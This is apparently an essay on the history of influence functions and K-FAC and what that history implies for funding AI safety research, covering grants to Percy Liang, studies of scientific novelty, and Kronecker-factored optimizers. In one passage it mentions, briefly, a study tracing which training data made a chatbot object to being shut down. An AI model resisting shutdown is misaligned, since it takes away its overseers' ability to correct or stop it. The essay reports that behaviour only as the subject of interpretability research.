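The Future of Life award funded AI safety research and came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In 2015 the institute chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016), the institute's page about the project, gives Liang's share as $255,160.

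In the proposal, Liang promised algorithms that would keep working when conditions change, learn the process behind the data from incomplete labels, and detect their own failures. The proposal does not mention influence functions, but an interview later added to the same page presents them as part of the team's work. In it, Liang explains that outliers or malicious examples in the training data can corrupt a model, and that influence functions can track how a single example affects a particular prediction.

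The grant may also have helped to suggest the question. Kumar lists a workshop on reliable machine learning, held at the 2016 ICML conference, among the project's workshops. Koh and Liang cite a paper from that workshop, *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, which looks for a small set of training labels that would correct a wrong prediction if changed. This is close to what they did a year later, though the citation alone does not prove that the workshop gave them the idea.

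The work of 1974 and 2015 had no safety purpose, but safety funding partly supported the 2017 revival. The optimization and statistics papers were also more closely related than their dates and titles suggest. Still, it would have been hard to foresee that they would produce a way to investigate which training stories made a chatbot object to being shut down.

### The argument, and how well it fits

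None of the papers in the table draws a lesson about how to fund research. The general argument for undirected research is much older. In his 1939 essay *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, the educator Abraham Flexner gave more credit for radio to the physicists James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had no practical aim, than to Guglielmo Marconi, who built the device.

The same reasoning can be applied to influence functions, although this is an inference from the documents and is not stated in them. Hampel could not have justified the derivative of an estimator by its use on language models, which did not yet exist. Martens and Grosse gave no sign that their optimizer would help anyone investigate an AI's behaviour. A funder who required every project to explain how it would reduce the risks of AI would have rejected both. The 2023 study would then have lacked its formula and its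 way of inverting the curvature matrix.

This argument is stronger for 1974 than for 2015. By 2015, AI safety was a small field with its own grants, and a researcher could have argued, vaguely but plausibly, that better curvature estimates would help people understand neural networks. It would still have been very hard to predict that they would do so through training data attribution.

Liang's award doesn't fully support either side. He had to explain how his research would make AI safer, and that requirement did not prevent the work on influence functions. But his explanation was about other topics, and if the institute had held him strictly to his proposal, it might have discouraged the most influential result. I would conclude from this one grant only that asking for a safety rationale may do little harm if the researcher remains free to change direction.

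Open Philanthropy, another large funder of safety research, made this freedom explicit. Its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* page records an award of $1,337,600 to Liang's group over four years from July 2017, too late to have paid for the influence-function paper. Its staff disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising, but chose to keep his research directions relatively open. The programme officer, Daniel Dewey, had doubted one line of research until Liang persuaded him it was likely to be useful. Influence functions were again not among the four topics Liang planned to start with.

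### A case chosen because it succeeded

People tell this history because it ended well, and they rarely tell the histories of the many estimators and optimizers from the same years that safety researchers never used. The case therefore cannot show how often undirected research turns out to be useful.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 undirected papers eventually helps AI safety, compared with one in 50 papers written for that purpose. A million undirected papers would then produce 1,000 success stories, and 5,000 directed papers would produce only 100. Yet a funder choosing one more paper to support would be 20 times as likely to succeed with a directed one.

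Research on how scientists combine distant ideas offers somewhat better evidence. Don Swanson (1986), in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, compared two groups of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that blood is often unusually viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small controlled trial in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease. He made the prediction before the trial, so hindsight did not create the connection. But this is only one example, and it became famous because it worked.

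In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013) analysed 17.9 million papers, including failures as well as successes. For every pair of journals that a paper cited together, they compared how often the pair occurred with how often it would occur by chance. Papers that cited mostly conventional pairs, plus a few very unusual ones, had about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 5% in their field and year. The 2023 study arguably fits this pattern, since most of it builds on familiar machine-learning research.

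Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans objected in 2014 that differences between disciplines confound the result. Some fields cite more widely and also collect more citations, so an unusual pair of journals may reflect a paper's field more than its originality. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan instead measured novelty using pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely to become very highly cited in the long run, but recognition took longer. A funder who judges results after two or three years could therefore undervalue them.

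These studies bear only indirectly on the argument about funding. They measure citations instead of practical benefit, and a paper can combine distant ideas whether or not it has a practical goal. They support keeping a wide range of research available to combine, but they don't compare directed with undirected grants.

### Each line of work had its own payoff

Robust statistics and K-FAC were both worth funding for reasons other than AI safety, so AI-safety funders did not need to pay for them. Statisticians needed to know whether a few bad measurements had distorted their results, and Google had an obvious interest in faster training.

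K-FAC has had mixed success as an optimizer. It did not replace simpler methods such as Adam for most large networks, partly because it is hard to implement correctly. Dangel and colleagues wrote their tutorial partly because some of them had been unable to test their own K-FAC code fully. The largest language models that Grosse and colleagues mention in connection with K-FAC training had 110 million parameters. They come from a 2023 study whose system saved time by computing K-FAC's matrices while processors would otherwise have been idle. K-FAC has done better in quantum chemistry, where David Pfau and colleagues used it in 2020 to train FermiNet, a network that approximates the behaviour of electrons in molecules.

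Related optimizers have gone further. Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced in 2018, adjusts a layer's gradient V in a way that resembles K-FAC's S⁻¹VA⁻¹:

*L⁻¹ᐟ⁴ V R⁻¹ᐟ⁴*

L and R are running sums of VVᵀ and VᵀV, so both come directly from the training gradients. SOAP (2024) runs Adam along the eigenvectors of L and R, much as EK-FAC measures curvature along the eigenvectors of K-FAC's two matrices.

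Muon, also from 2024, adjusts each layer's update to be equally strong in every direction in which it acts, without storing L or R. Shampoo would do the same if it used only the current gradient. Suppose that gradient has strength 100 in one direction and 1 in another. In the first direction, L and R both have the value 10,000, whose fourth root is 10, so Shampoo divides 100 by 10 twice and gets 1. In the second direction, the strength stays at 1.

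A version of Shampoo won one of the two tracks of AlgoPerf, a 2024 competition between training algorithms, by training networks 28% faster on average than the baseline. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters. But the advantage over Adam may shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Kaiyue Wen, David Hall, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang, 2025) found that the best optimizers of this kind were 1.4 times as fast as a carefully tuned version of Adam for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

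By the start of 2026, Kronecker-style optimizers were therefore practical tools for training large models, though K-FAC was not the one most developers chose. Shampoo grew out of a different algorithm, AdaGrad, so this success was not all due to K-FAC. But the record shows that research on such methods had commercial value without any benefit to safety.

This considerably weakens the argument as advice to safety funders. The case shows that they can benefit from research they did not pay for, which is a reason to want somebody to fund it. But they might still do more good by spending their own limited budgets on work that nobody else will support. A defender of undirected research could reply that K-FAC's commercial value was a poor guide to its value for attribution. Someone who judged it in 2020 only by how many developers trained large networks with it could reasonably have called it a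 dead end.

### Who made the connection, and whether K-FAC was needed

The people who applied influence functions to a 52-billion-parameter model did so because they were worried about AI. Anthropic gave them the models, the computing power and engineers such as Nelson Elhage, who built the core infrastructure. One could conclude that directed research did the important part and undirected research only supplied materials.

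The earlier steps do not fit this account as well. Barshan and colleagues wanted better explanations for users when they brought in K-FAC. Bae and colleagues list explaining predictions, correcting labels and making models fairer among the reasons for studying influence functions, but do not mention risks from advanced AI. Grosse had also worked with curvature matrices for years before he turned to safety. Undirected research may matter as much for the people it trains as for the methods it produces, although one career is weak evidence of this.

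A different approximation might also have worked, and someone else might well have developed one if the 2015 paper had never appeared. Heskes had partly anticipated K-FAC, and Daniel Povey and colleagues developed a similar approximation at the same time as Martens and Grosse. Kronecker-factored curvature is also not always necessary. *Under the Influence* found that K-FAC did best overall in its tests, but it cites earlier work on fine-tuned models in which EK-FAC often did no better than comparing gradients without any curvature.

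The substitutes for K-FAC, however, came from much the same kind of research. Arnoldi iteration dates from 1951, LiSSA was an optimizer, and conjugate gradients and random projection were standard numerical tools long before anyone applied them to language models. Losing K-FAC alone might have changed little, but without any of these methods, safety researchers would have had a formula they could not compute. This is a reason to support statistics and optimization broadly, but it hardly helps a funder choose which project to support next.
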